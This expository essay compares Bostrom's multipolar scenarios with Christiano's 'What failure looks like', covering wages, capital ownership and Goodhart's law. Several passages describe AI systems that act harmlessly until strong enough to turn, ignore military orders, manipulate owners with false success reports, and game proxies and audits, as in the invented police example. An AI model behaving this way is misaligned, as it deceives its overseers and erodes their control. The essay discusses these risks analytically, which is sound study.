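# From Bostrom's multipolar scenarios (2014) to Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019)

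## The 2014 chapter, the 2019 post and the terms they share

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses what could happen once machines far exceed humans in general intelligence. For much of the book he considers a single machine that pulls ahead of all others and takes control of the world. In chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", he turns to a world with many such machines and no ruler. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described in the forum post *What failure looks like* (2019) how humanity might lose control of its future without any single machine seizing it. Both describe trouble that comes from many systems under competitive pressure, though they wrote in very different forms and started from different assumptions.

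### Chapter 11 and its place in the book

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote a scholarly book of fifteen chapters, published by a university press, with more than forty pages of endnotes. In the preface, he warns that many of its points are "probably wrong" (p. viii). Chapter 11, which begins on p. 159, relies on vocabulary from earlier chapters, where he sets out at length how one superintelligence might come to dominate.

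Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last (pp. 63–64). A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes, hours or days. If a machine matched an ordinary adult on a Monday and vastly outthought the whole of humanity by the Thursday (an invented case), that would be a fast takeoff. He expresses the speed of the process as a ratio (p. 65):

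rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance can rise steeply because a capable enough system begins to contribute design effort itself. If the machine does all the work on itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, and growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls as the machine improves (p. 76). Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive, but he did not rule out a slow one (pp. 65, 77).

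The speed of the takeoff affects how many winners there are. In a fast takeoff, the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other had started, but in a slow one, several projects would probably take off at the same time (pp. 78, 82). A project that is far enough ahead has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. For example, a laboratory would have this advantage if its machine could disable every rival project before any of them caught up.

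If the leader uses that advantage to suppress its competitors, it can form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom defines the term abstractly enough to include a world democracy or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement (p. 83). In his essay *What is a Singleton?*, he adds a moral code that spreads to everyone because those who follow it favor others who do the same.

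A multipolar scenario is a world after the arrival of superintelligence in which several powerful agents compete and none rules. One example would be rival states that each rely on a superintelligent system, with none able to subdue the rest. Later usage is looser. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, which is already true today.

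Bostrom gives two reasons for examining a multipolar world (p. 159). The first is that some people might hope a society of competing AIs would keep its members in order and so solve the control problem, his name for the difficulty of controlling what a superintelligence would do. He had already found limits to this idea in chapter 9 and wanted to examine it more fully. The second is that a multipolar world might come about without anyone having chosen it as a safety measure. He says at the outset that such a world would not necessarily be attractive or lasting.

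Bostrom can use different evidence to forecast a world of many agents than to forecast a singleton. What happens under a singleton depends almost entirely on its values, so a forecaster has little to use beyond the laws of physics, the intermediate aims that almost any agent would find useful, and guesses about this particular agent's final goals. When there are many agents, their interactions constrain the result, so game theory, economics and evolutionary theory can inform the forecast. Bostrom uses these fields to identify some salient possibilities and challenge unsupported assumptions, but does not claim that they yield a precise picture (pp. 159–160).

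Bostrom's opening economic scenario assumes low regulation, strong protection of property rights and a moderately rapid introduction of cheap digital minds (p. 160). He credits this type of model chiefly to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* illustrates the approach with a growth model in which machines at first make human labor more valuable, and later take over most jobs and can lower wages. The scenario would change if a government restricted the copying of digital minds, or if machines managed to take wealth from the humans who own it, a possibility Bostrom also raises (p. 166).

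Some of the digital minds in the chapter are artificial from the start. Others are emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains that think and work as those people would. Bostrom imagines employers who train emulated customer-service agents for years, pick the best, and make millions of fresh copies of them every day (p. 168). He expected the period of human-like emulations to be short, since they would do the research that produced much better artificial minds (p. 169).

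From this starting point he works through wages, capital and population growth, then considers what life would be like for the machine workers, including whether they would be conscious and whether they would enjoy their work. The last part of the chapter, from p. 176, is about whether a world that began as multipolar might later merge into a singleton. The chapter is about twenty-five pages long. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes from January 2015 for an online reading group on the book, says the small space given to multipolar scenarios probably does not reflect any broad agreement that a singleton is more likely or more important. It describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view.

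### The post of March 2019

Christiano published his post on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. It is a ten-minute read by LessWrong's estimate, with no bibliography or formal model, and Christiano argues mostly from short examples. He opens with what he calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thinks failure will probably not look like this, and offers a two-part picture that he considers more realistic.

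Part I is about the gap between what people can measure and what they want. A police force can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crimes, but preventing crime requires it to understand what it is doing. Machine learning widens the gap because it lets people search vast numbers of strategies for reaching any goal that gives quick, measurable feedback. People try to use this power through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as corporate profit for value to consumers. For a time they can fix a proxy when it goes wrong, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to fix, and the pursuit of measurable goals replaces human intention in setting society's course. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

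Part II, "going out with a bang", is about influence-seeking patterns, Christiano's term for any policy, organism or organization that tends to expand its own influence, such as a corrupt bureaucrat. Machine learning searches through enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well in training. Influence-seeking policies would perform well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. The resulting systems would be useful and look harmless for as long as that served them. In a correlated automation failure, many automated systems fail together, either from a shared cause or because one failure sets off the next. Once society can no longer recover from such a failure, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start a collapse. People would then face capable influence-seeking machines that they probably couldn't get rid of. Christiano also allows for a quieter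 version, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Christiano limited both parts of the post to what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, even if it does so incompetently. A travel assistant that books the wrong flight because it misheard the date is still intent-aligned, but one that steers its user to a worse flight to earn a commission is not.

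The post therefore describes a future in which people fail to solve intent alignment, which Christiano did not think likely. In a reply below the post, he said his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wei Dai, one of the first commenters, had at first read the post as an account of AI risk in general, and proposed five further scenarios that it left out or underplayed. In one, AI-powered persuasion leaves all humans effectively insane, and in another, AI-run companies merge until one system controls a whole economy. Christiano replied that he saw the merging of AIs as a factor that would make his own scenario worse, and mass persuasion as a problem distinct from intent alignment itself. Wei Dai was not fully satisfied with how Christiano classified the scenarios, and worried that a single vivid story would lead readers to overlook the other dangers.

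In *What failure looks like*, Christiano also assumed that society would have deployed AI fairly broadly before things went wrong, which becomes less likely the faster the takeoff. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would move back toward the caricature he had started from, and the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

On takeoff speed, Christiano's post and chapter 11 of Bostrom's book are closer to each other than either is to the hours-long takeoff elsewhere in the book. Christiano says that he is scared "even if we have several years", which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Digital minds also arrive moderately rapidly in chapter 11.

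### Whether the post reworks the chapter

Christiano never presented the 2019 post as a reworking of chapter 11, so calling it one can mislead. The post names neither Bostrom nor the book. Christiano writes in a parenthesis, "None of the concerns in this post are novel", but does not say where they came from. His opening line about a "decisive advantage" sounds like Bostrom. If the phrase does echo Bostrom, it echoes chapter 5, and Christiano uses it for the scenario he is setting aside.

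Some readers have connected Christiano's post with Bostrom's multipolar scenarios. LessWrong's wiki entry on multipolar scenarios cites Bostrom's book as a source for the idea, and a digest of the debate about Christiano's post is filed under the same heading. In a later review on the forum, the user niplav described the takeoff in Christiano's worldview as relatively continuous and "somewhat multipolar". Another reader, Zack M. Davis, took Part I to be the dark counterpart of Christiano's 2013 essay "Why Might the Future Be Good?", which would mean that the post draws partly on ideas from before Bostrom's book came out. Part II reminded him of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, except that here the turn happens piecemeal in many systems across society. The treacherous turn comes from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (p. 116), where Bostrom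 is discussing a single system.

In his 2014 book's acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks Christiano, among several dozen people, for extensive discussions that helped clarify his thinking (p. ix). Christiano was also writing about similar economic questions that year. In May, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) suggested that whoever holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may shape the world for a very long time, whereas the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the present.

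That August, Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) predicted much faster economic growth, a fall in human wages to very low levels, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He thought the fall in wages, which is also where Bostrom's chapter starts, was the most robust of these predictions. He considered the change in values more speculative and probably negative, but more important in the long run. He did not expect any of the changes to come in sudden jumps. The 2019 post does not repeat the wage prediction, but it returns to the point about values, ending Part I with current human values as just one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

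There is at least one more point of contact between those essays and the 2019 post. The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* covers, among other topics, what the world might look like if several states or other actors developed AI at the same time, which is a multipolar question. No discussion by Christiano of chapter 11 itself from 2014 to 2019 has been found, though he may well have mentioned it in an old comment thread, given how much he and Bostrom had talked. The known record supports shared concerns and personal acquaintance, but it does not show that Christiano wrote the post with the chapter in mind.

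The two accounts also begin at different moments. Bostrom starts by supposing that machine workers are already cheaper and more capable than humans in virtually all jobs (p. 160). Christiano explained in the comments that Part I covers the last moments in which people could still have done something to avoid doom, and that this period might seem quite brief to an onlooker. Much of what he describes would therefore be over before a multipolar scenario in Bostrom's sense had fully begun.

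## Wages, population and ownership when machines do the work

In his economic argument (pp. 160–166 of the book), Bostrom assumes that machine workers outdo people in virtually all jobs and that their owners can copy them quickly. He then works out what would happen to wages, who would receive the income that workers lose, and whether a rich society could stay rich if its population kept growing. Christiano left nearly all of this out of *What failure looks like*. The main thing he kept was ownership, which protects humans in Bostrom's argument but not in his own.

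### Wages and the horse analogy

If a machine can do a job as well as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. Firms would keep adding machine workers as long as each new one earned more than it cost. Bostrom concludes that wages would fall to the marginal cost of the machines, which is the cost of putting one more of them to work (p. 162). For example, a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour could charge only about 50 cents once an equally good program that costs 50 cents an hour to run is on general sale (both figures are invented). Bostrom expects the machines to be efficient enough to push wages far below what a person needs to live on.

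Hanson had reached a similar result with his growth model, in which wages eventually fall as fast as the price of computers. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18* say he also studied an economy of emulations in much more detail than Bostrom did, down to how fast different employees would run and how big the cities would be. Once one skilled person agreed to be copied, the copies could fill an entire occupation without further training. A participant in the group pointed out that employers would only need people willing to be copied on the understanding that the copies would earn little, so they would not have to search hard for unusually submissive minds. Everybody else in the occupation would then have to compete with those copies.

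So far, machinery has mostly raised wages, because it has made the people who use it more productive. Bostrom accepts this, but he thinks a technology can first complement labor, making it more valuable, and later substitute for it. In his example, carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, and then cars and tractors replaced them (p. 161). The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s.

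The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how horses stayed in use through many earlier inventions. Canals let a horse do far more work than before, and when railways took over some of the transport, people found other uses for horses. Only the internal combustion engine was general enough to end this pattern. In 1915, a tractor company was still assuring its customers that they would always have to keep some horses.

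The number of horses in the United States later recovered to just under 10 million, which Bostrom attributes to richer Americans taking up riding for pleasure (pp. 162–163). He thinks some people might similarly keep their jobs, because wealthy customers might prefer human athletes, artists or leaders to machines that perform just as well. But even after the recovery, there were fewer than 40% as many horses as in 1915, and their numbers depended on what their owners happened to enjoy. Bostrom also considers the analogy inexact, because nobody has yet built a complete substitute for the horse. If someone sold a cheap machine that ran on hay and looked, smelled and behaved like a horse, he would expect demand for real horses to fall further (p. 161).

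In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that smart machines would always complement people rather than replace them, though not always the same people as today. He had just heard a doctor describe her work, which sounded to him like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He expected the people who worked best with the machines to become extremely wealthy and to pay others well for personal services of this kind. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does relatively best.

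Katja Grace, who wrote the reading group's notes, argued that complementarity has a limit. She found it hard to imagine a person earning more than it costs to run a machine that can do everything the person can do. She also suspected that Cowen's view was closer to Bostrom's than it sounded. The two views are similar in one respect, since Cowen's well-paid personal servants resemble the human workers whom Bostrom's trillionaires hire at a premium.

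Comparative advantage suggests that hiring a person will be worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Bostrom makes this point in an endnote and adds that the work might not even pay for the extra food it requires (pp. 287–288). In his example, a person needs $1 a day to survive, each hour of labor adds 2 cents to the cost of food, and the wage is 1 cent an hour. People would then do better to live on their capital and not work.

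The disagreement between Cowen and Grace turns on how completely machines can replace people, and economists are still working on that question. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), physical capital and labor produce output together, and the labor is itself a mixture of human and artificial work. Income from human labor need not disappear in this model even as automation becomes almost complete. People may become productive enough at the remaining tasks, or have enough capital to work with, to make up for the shrinking number of tasks. Whether additional artificial labor raises or lowers human earnings depends on the sign of

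1 − α − ρ

where α is the weight of capital in production and ρ measures how easily artificial labor replaces human labor. When ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes and the expression equals −α, which is negative, so additional machine workers reduce what people earn. This is close to the case Bostrom assumes. If α were 0.3 (an illustrative value), additional machine workers would raise human earnings as long as ρ stayed below 0.7.

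### Capital income and who would receive it

Unlike horses, humans can own capital, and Bostrom counts the machines themselves as capital (pp. 161–162). He starts from the long-standing split of world income, with about 30% going to owners of capital and about 70% to workers. If wages fell to almost nothing, capital's share would approach 100%, and the machines would also make the economy vastly larger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that world income grows from 100 to 1,000 while capital's share rises from 30% to almost 100%. Capital income would grow about thirty-three-fold. If humans still owned all the capital, their total income would be ten times what it was before, even though hardly anyone earned a wage.

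A large total does not help people who own no part of it. Bostrom points out that 30% of the population in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth, and that many of them are young, middle-class people with student loans or credit card debt (p. 162). He suggests several ways such people might still share in the gains. Members of a pension scheme would benefit if the scheme held investments, but many European schemes pay pensions out of current workers' contributions, which could dry up in a period of sudden mass unemployment (p. 287). Rich people might also give away some of their new fortunes, and even a tiny fraction would be a very large sum. Grace adds the idea of acquiring capital in advance, and quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at eighteen, with a temporary ban on selling it.

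Governments could also tax profits and pay everyone an income. Bostrom thinks voters could bring this about, since humans, unlike horses, can organize politically (p. 163). He calculates that a pension of $90,000 a year for each of 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, ten times world output at the time. World output had grown about nineteenfold over the previous century. If it grew at the same rate for two more centuries while the population stayed constant, the pension would cost about 3% of world output (p. 287), and machine intelligence might bring that much growth far sooner.

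The pension depends on a government that answers to humans and on a population that does not grow, and copyable minds could undermine both. One participant in the reading group observed that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and no one to buy elections. It would be hard to keep all three principles once people could pay to create new voters cheaply and quickly. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter to the economy, as owners of robots, and stock market indices reflect less and less how well people live.

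### Population growth and the clan model

Bostrom first assumes a constant human population, then considers the Malthusian condition, in which population grows until most members earn only enough to survive and replace themselves. He thinks humans lived in roughly this condition for most of their history, and that the prosperity since the Industrial Revolution is a brief exception (pp. 163–164). Families in rich countries now have few children, but in the long run, groups that want many children will make up a growing share of the population. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose culture encourages large families.

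A population of digital minds could grow to its long-run limit almost at once. Bostrom imagines a population of emulations or AIs doubling in minutes (p. 165). A program that doubled every ten minutes would have more than 16 million copies after four hours. Copying would stop when all the available hardware was in use, and the minds would then have to compete for it.

Some members of the reading group hoped that settlers could stay ahead of the problem by spreading through space. Another replied that the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, so a population that can grow exponentially would eventually outgrow it.

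Private property might offer some protection, and Bostrom explores this with a simple model of clans, which may be families, closed communities or states (p. 165). Each clan starts with some property and chooses its own policy on saving and reproduction. Bostrom gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that two clans start with the same number of members and the same capital, and that the capital of each grows by 10% a period. The population of the cautious clan grows by 5% a period and that of the prolific clan by 20%. After n periods, each member's wealth, as a multiple of what it was at the start, is

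(1.10 ÷ (1 + population growth rate))ⁿ

After 20 periods the two clans look like this, with every figure a multiple of its starting value:

| Clan | Total capital | Population | Wealth per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (population grows 5%) | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Prolific (population grows 20%) | 6.7 | 38.3 | 0.18 |

The last figure assumes that members of the prolific clan can survive on 18% of the clan's original wealth per person. If they needed 25%, they would reach that limit after about 16 periods, and deaths would then slow the clan's population growth to 10%, the rate at which its capital grows. Bostrom calls this an internal Malthusian condition, because it need not spread to the cautious clan, whose members keep getting richer. Other clans in his model spend their capital early, and their descendants have to live by their labor or die.

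Redistribution would spread the poverty to both clans. If a government pooled their wealth after 20 periods and divided it equally, each person would have about a third of what people had at the start, because the prolific clan would make up more than nine-tenths of the population by then. Continued sharing would bring everyone closer to subsistence. Bostrom's universal pension would rescue people who own nothing, but it could not last if the recipients multiplied without limit. A society that wanted to keep paying it would also have to control reproduction, including the copying of digital minds.

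### Whether careful owners would be safe

Bostrom suggested that most humans in a Malthusian world might be idle and very poor, living on small savings or subsidies (p. 166). Grace did not find this especially likely. She argued in *Superintelligence 18* that biological humans would do quite well as long as they had some capital, did not lose most of it to theft or artful maneuvering, and avoided very rapid population growth. None of these risks seemed very large to her.

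Bostrom was less confident that humans could keep their share. An investor with both money and exceptional skill can earn more than one with only money, so machines might earn higher returns than humans (p. 165). Suppose, again using invented rates, that humans begin with 90% of all capital and earn 5% a period, while machines earn 10%. After 100 periods, humans would own about 8% of the total, although their wealth would have grown about 130-fold.

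Humans could also lose their property outright if machines found legal or illegal ways to take it (p. 166). In an endnote, Bostrom credits Carl Shulman with a point about how long that property would have to stay safe (p. 287). If events in the digital world ran a thousand times faster than outside, a person who hoped to live another fifty years would need digital society to remain stable and friendly to humans for 50,000 of its own years. Even if the risk of a ruinous upheaval were only 0.01% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be less than 1%.

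Bostrom thought the gap in returns would close if people solved the control problem, because a machine could then manage a person's savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest (p. 165). He also thought total human wealth could grow even if people completely failed to solve it, provided that property rights held (p. 166). In another endnote, he suggests that humans who might be too feeble to defend their entitlements could give power of attorney to "AI fiduciaries", who would manage their money and represent them politically (p. 288). Human owners in his scenario would therefore depend heavily on machine managers, and he does not explore in this part of the chapter what would happen if the managers served some other purpose.

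### Wealth on paper in the 2019 post

Christiano's post is about a world in which people have failed to make such managers trustworthy. It doesn't include emulations or forecast wages or population, but it does describe investors who "own" shares of increasingly profitable corporations (the quotation marks are Christiano's). For a time, some of them use their profits to influence the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an influence when they have not. Nobody has to take their shares, which remain legally registered in their names.

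Christiano gives the difference between a person's wealth on paper and their effective control over resources as one example of the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Bostrom is counting what humans own when he writes that human wealth could grow even if the control problem remained unsolved. Christiano could accept that forecast and still think that humans had lost control of their future. He himself writes that people "really will be getting richer for a while". He also expects the system to optimize partly for looking prosperous, so rising wealth would not show that all was well.

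Most investors today lack full control of their money because they rely on fund managers whom they cannot fully check. Christiano acknowledges that the early stages of the problem with AI would look much like this, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of ordinary shareholders. He sees a difference of degree, but one that could become very large. Investors can use an audit to identify and dismiss a dishonest fund manager because the auditors understand what the manager did. Christiano expects human reasoning to fall too far behind for such checks to keep working.

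Christiano also describes cruder losses. In Part II of "What failure looks like", an automated corporation may "take the money and run", which closely resembles the expropriation that Bostrom feared.

The accounts of one household, again with invented figures, show how the two dangers differ. At the start, the household earns $70,000 a year in wages and $3,000 from shares, and it decides for itself how to use all of it. In the 2014 column, its wages have fallen by 99% and its income from shares has grown about thirty-three-fold, as in the earlier illustration. Christiano doesn't forecast wages in the post, so in the 2019 columns wages stay the same and income from shares grows to the same final level as in the 2014 column.

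| Yearly income | At the start | Bostrom (2014), after the transition | Christiano (2019), early | Christiano (2019), late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $70,000 | $700 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Income from shares | $3,000 | $100,000 | $9,000 | $100,000 |
| Total on the statement | $73,000 | $100,700 | $79,000 | $170,000 |
| Money used as the household intends | $73,000 | $100,700 | $79,000 | $60,000 |

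In the last column, the household spends $60,000 on food, housing and other things it can check for itself. It tries to do some good with the other $110,000, perhaps by paying for a campaign to clean up rivers and investing in companies it admires. Its advisers send convincing reports of success while the money goes to other purposes. The household has more than doubled its income on paper, but it controls less money than it did at the start.

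A neighbor who owned no shares would fare very differently. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the neighbor would have $700 a year, too little to survive on without help, and would know it immediately. Under Christiano's, the neighbor would still earn $70,000 and might notice little, at least at first. Bostrom's economic danger falls first on people without property, while Christiano's can reach people who own a great deal without showing up in their bank statements.

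### What the later account lost by leaving out labor

In 2014 Christiano predicted very low wages, so he had not overlooked the possibility. He may have left it out of "What failure looks like" because the post is about failures of intent alignment, and wages could collapse whether or not the machines did what their owners wanted. Without it, his argument also assumes less than Bostrom's. Machines need not be cheaper than people in nearly every job, and people could begin to lose control while most of them were still employed.

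Workers have power because other people need them. They can strike or leave, soldiers can refuse an order, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. In "What failure looks like", human influence rests mostly on people thinking and talking about the future they want, and it weakens as machines come to reason better than they do. Christiano expects popular movements for reform to fail because they will be poorly directed and because any country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. A fall in the demand for labor would explain this failure more simply, because institutions that didn't need the reformers' work could ignore them with little risk. Readers could also have watched for that fall in labor's share of income, which statisticians already measure. Bostrom describes the loss of jobs, but he relies on politics to protect the unemployed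 and does not ask why a state that no longer needed their work would keep listening to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) returns to the role of labor. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. Labor has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and firms cater to most people because they have these earnings to spend. The paper compares a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. If such a state also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. Redistribution could keep people fed, but they would depend on a government over which they had lost their economic leverage. Owning capital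 might keep people wealthy while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions, until most economic activity had little to do with human needs. All this could happen even if each AI system did its own task as specified, a possibility that Christiano's focus on intent alignment had left aside.

As of October 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and commercial AI systems are trained on data rather than copied from a particular person's brain. These systems have taken over parts of many jobs, but people still do most paid work, so Bostrom's starting assumption does not yet hold. Present wages are a poor test of his forecast because wages could rise before they fall. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, they grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

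## How optimizing easily measured proxies takes control from people

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains how people could keep their jobs, votes and property and still lose their influence over where society is heading.

### The argument in seven steps

Christiano begins with a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a model of his behavior and search for whatever will get his vote. Neither method does much to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. An adviser can't quickly tell which advice on that was good, and so has to understand the question.

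1. Trial and error works for goals with quick, measurable results. An adviser can soon find out which arguments persuade a person, but not which ones have helped that person figure out what is true. (Christiano credits Wei Dai with making this pair crisp.)
2. Machine learning widens the gap, because machines can try far more strategies than people can and keep those that score well.
3. Institutions already favor goals they can measure, and machine learning strengthens that habit.
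4. People try to direct the new power with proxies, which gradually part from what they stood for. A company that once made its profit by serving customers ends up making it by manipulating them and capturing its regulators. Legislation that aims to look like a solution ends up weakening people's ability to see the problem.
5. For a while, people notice these failures, improve the proxies and add restrictions.
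6. As the system grows more complex, human reasoning can no longer manage the repairs. People hand them over to another process of trial and error, which also pursues something measurable, perhaps over a longer period.
7. Large-scale attempts at reform then meet opposition from the systems already in place, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

The early steps describe familiar problems. Ben Pace's *Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the post and its comments, treats how much these problems are already damaging civilization as an open question. Most of the new ideas are in the last two steps, which Christiano covers in only a few sentences.

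Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) was an attempt to explain this part of the story in more detail, and it gave five reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process. An organization or state that gave up the systems would fall behind its rivals. People who profited from them would lobby against restrictions. The harm would be hard to demonstrate, because the clearest statistics would all be improving. Society would come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them. If machines did most of doctors' work, for example, most medical schools would probably close.

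Clarke's last reason is that the systems might resist correction, even without any plot. He imagines an automated police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day. It could give better protection to people who don't complain, which would leave reformers with less evidence that something was wrong.

Clarke compares the whole process to the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, and trade with the British at first made the Māori richer. But the sales let in so many settlers that the Māori lost much of their control over the country's future, and the British later confiscated land and waged war. A group can thus lose its influence through bargains that benefit each member at the time. However, the settlers could plan years ahead, and it is disputed whether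 the machines in Part I would need that ability.

### A police force scored on reported crime

Invented numbers make Christiano's policing example easier to follow. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. An automated system decides how to spend a budget of 500 units, and the city scores it on how much reported crime falls. Preventing a crime costs 5 units, and suppressing a report costs 1.

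Suppression's advantage is larger than it first appears, because the system can't predict which crimes victims would report. Preventing one crime removes only half a report on average, so removing a whole report through prevention takes 10 units. If the system spent everything on prevention, there would be 900 crimes and 450 reports. If it spent everything on suppression, there would still be 1,000 crimes but no reports. Any search that ranks strategies by reported crime will put suppression first, even if the system has no ill will toward victims.

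The city might respond with an audit, in which inspectors compare the calls police received with the crimes they recorded. If the audit raised the cost of suppressing a report to 6 units, suppression would cost more than preventing a crime. The system would still suppress reports, because prevention costs 10 units for each report it removes. If the audit raised the cost of suppression to 12 units, prevention would be the cheaper way to reduce reports, and the proxy would work as the city intended.

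A more capable system can search through more strategies. Suppose it discovers that a longer reporting form makes many victims give up, and that this takes 2 units for each report lost. The inspectors find nothing wrong, because the police record every report that reaches them.

| Situation | Cheapest way to remove one report | Reported crimes | Actual crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system spends anything | none | 500 | 1,000 |
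| No audit | Suppress it (1 unit) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Audit | Prevent two crimes (10 units) | 450 | 900 |
| Audit and a wider search | Lengthen the form (2 units) | 250 | 1,000 |

An official who compared reported crime in the last two rows would conclude that the wider search had nearly halved crime, when it had undone the only real improvement. The city could shorten the form, but it can only block strategies that somebody has recognized, and a wider search is useful to the system mainly because it finds ones that nobody has. Officials could also survey a random sample of residents about crimes they had suffered. That would expose the trick with the form, but it would also give the system a reason to influence residents' answers.

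If designing audits became too difficult, the city might give that job to a second system and score it on how few discrepancies remained between calls and records. The second system could score well by improving the records or by auditing the stations least likely to have discrepancies. The city would then need a way to check the auditor, which is the difficulty Christiano describes in step 6.

Police officers have gamed crime figures without help from machines. Clarke describes CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which has influenced officers' promotion and pay. He says it made cities much safer at first but later led officers to record crimes wrongly or not at all. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If they were right, the proxy had become much less accurate, but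 it did reflect a real fall in crime. Clarke thinks the pressure to meet targets may still have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

The officers were eventually caught, and Clarke thinks tampering by machine-learning systems might be harder to detect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He considers such a system easier to interpret than a human, so replacing officers one by one would not necessarily make a police force more opaque. He allowed that a single system replacing the whole institution might. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can question the editor.

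### Goodhart's law and its variants

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Christiano doesn't mention it in the post, but Pace calls Part I a classic case of it.

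Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest and, they say, impossible to avoid. Every imperfect measure contains some error:

measure = goal + noise

When a proxy measures the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. The players chosen will tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but higher scorers are still better on average, so this effect could not by itself produce the losses Christiano describes.

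In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. In the invented city, a fall from 500 reports to 450 would usually mean less crime, but a fall to zero almost certainly would not.

Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a measure breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' test scores does not change what they have learned.

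Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the best-known version, the cobra effect, someone sets a reward and the agent finds a way to earn it that the person had not considered. The name comes from a bounty that British authorities in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes.

The post relies mostly on this adversarial variant. The city rewards its system for low reported crime, much as the authorities rewarded people for dead snakes, and the system gets the reward by manipulating the crime figures. Extremal effects also contribute, because a strong optimizer moves society far from the conditions in which people chose the proxy.

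In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure merely wastes effort, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is extremely large. If huge errors are much more common than huge successes, the very highest scores will mostly be errors. Christiano's argument in Part I depends on the strong form holding, at least eventually.

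Harm can also come from scarcity. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, since any resources left there could have raised the score. In Neth's example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, and what they can achieve is limited by

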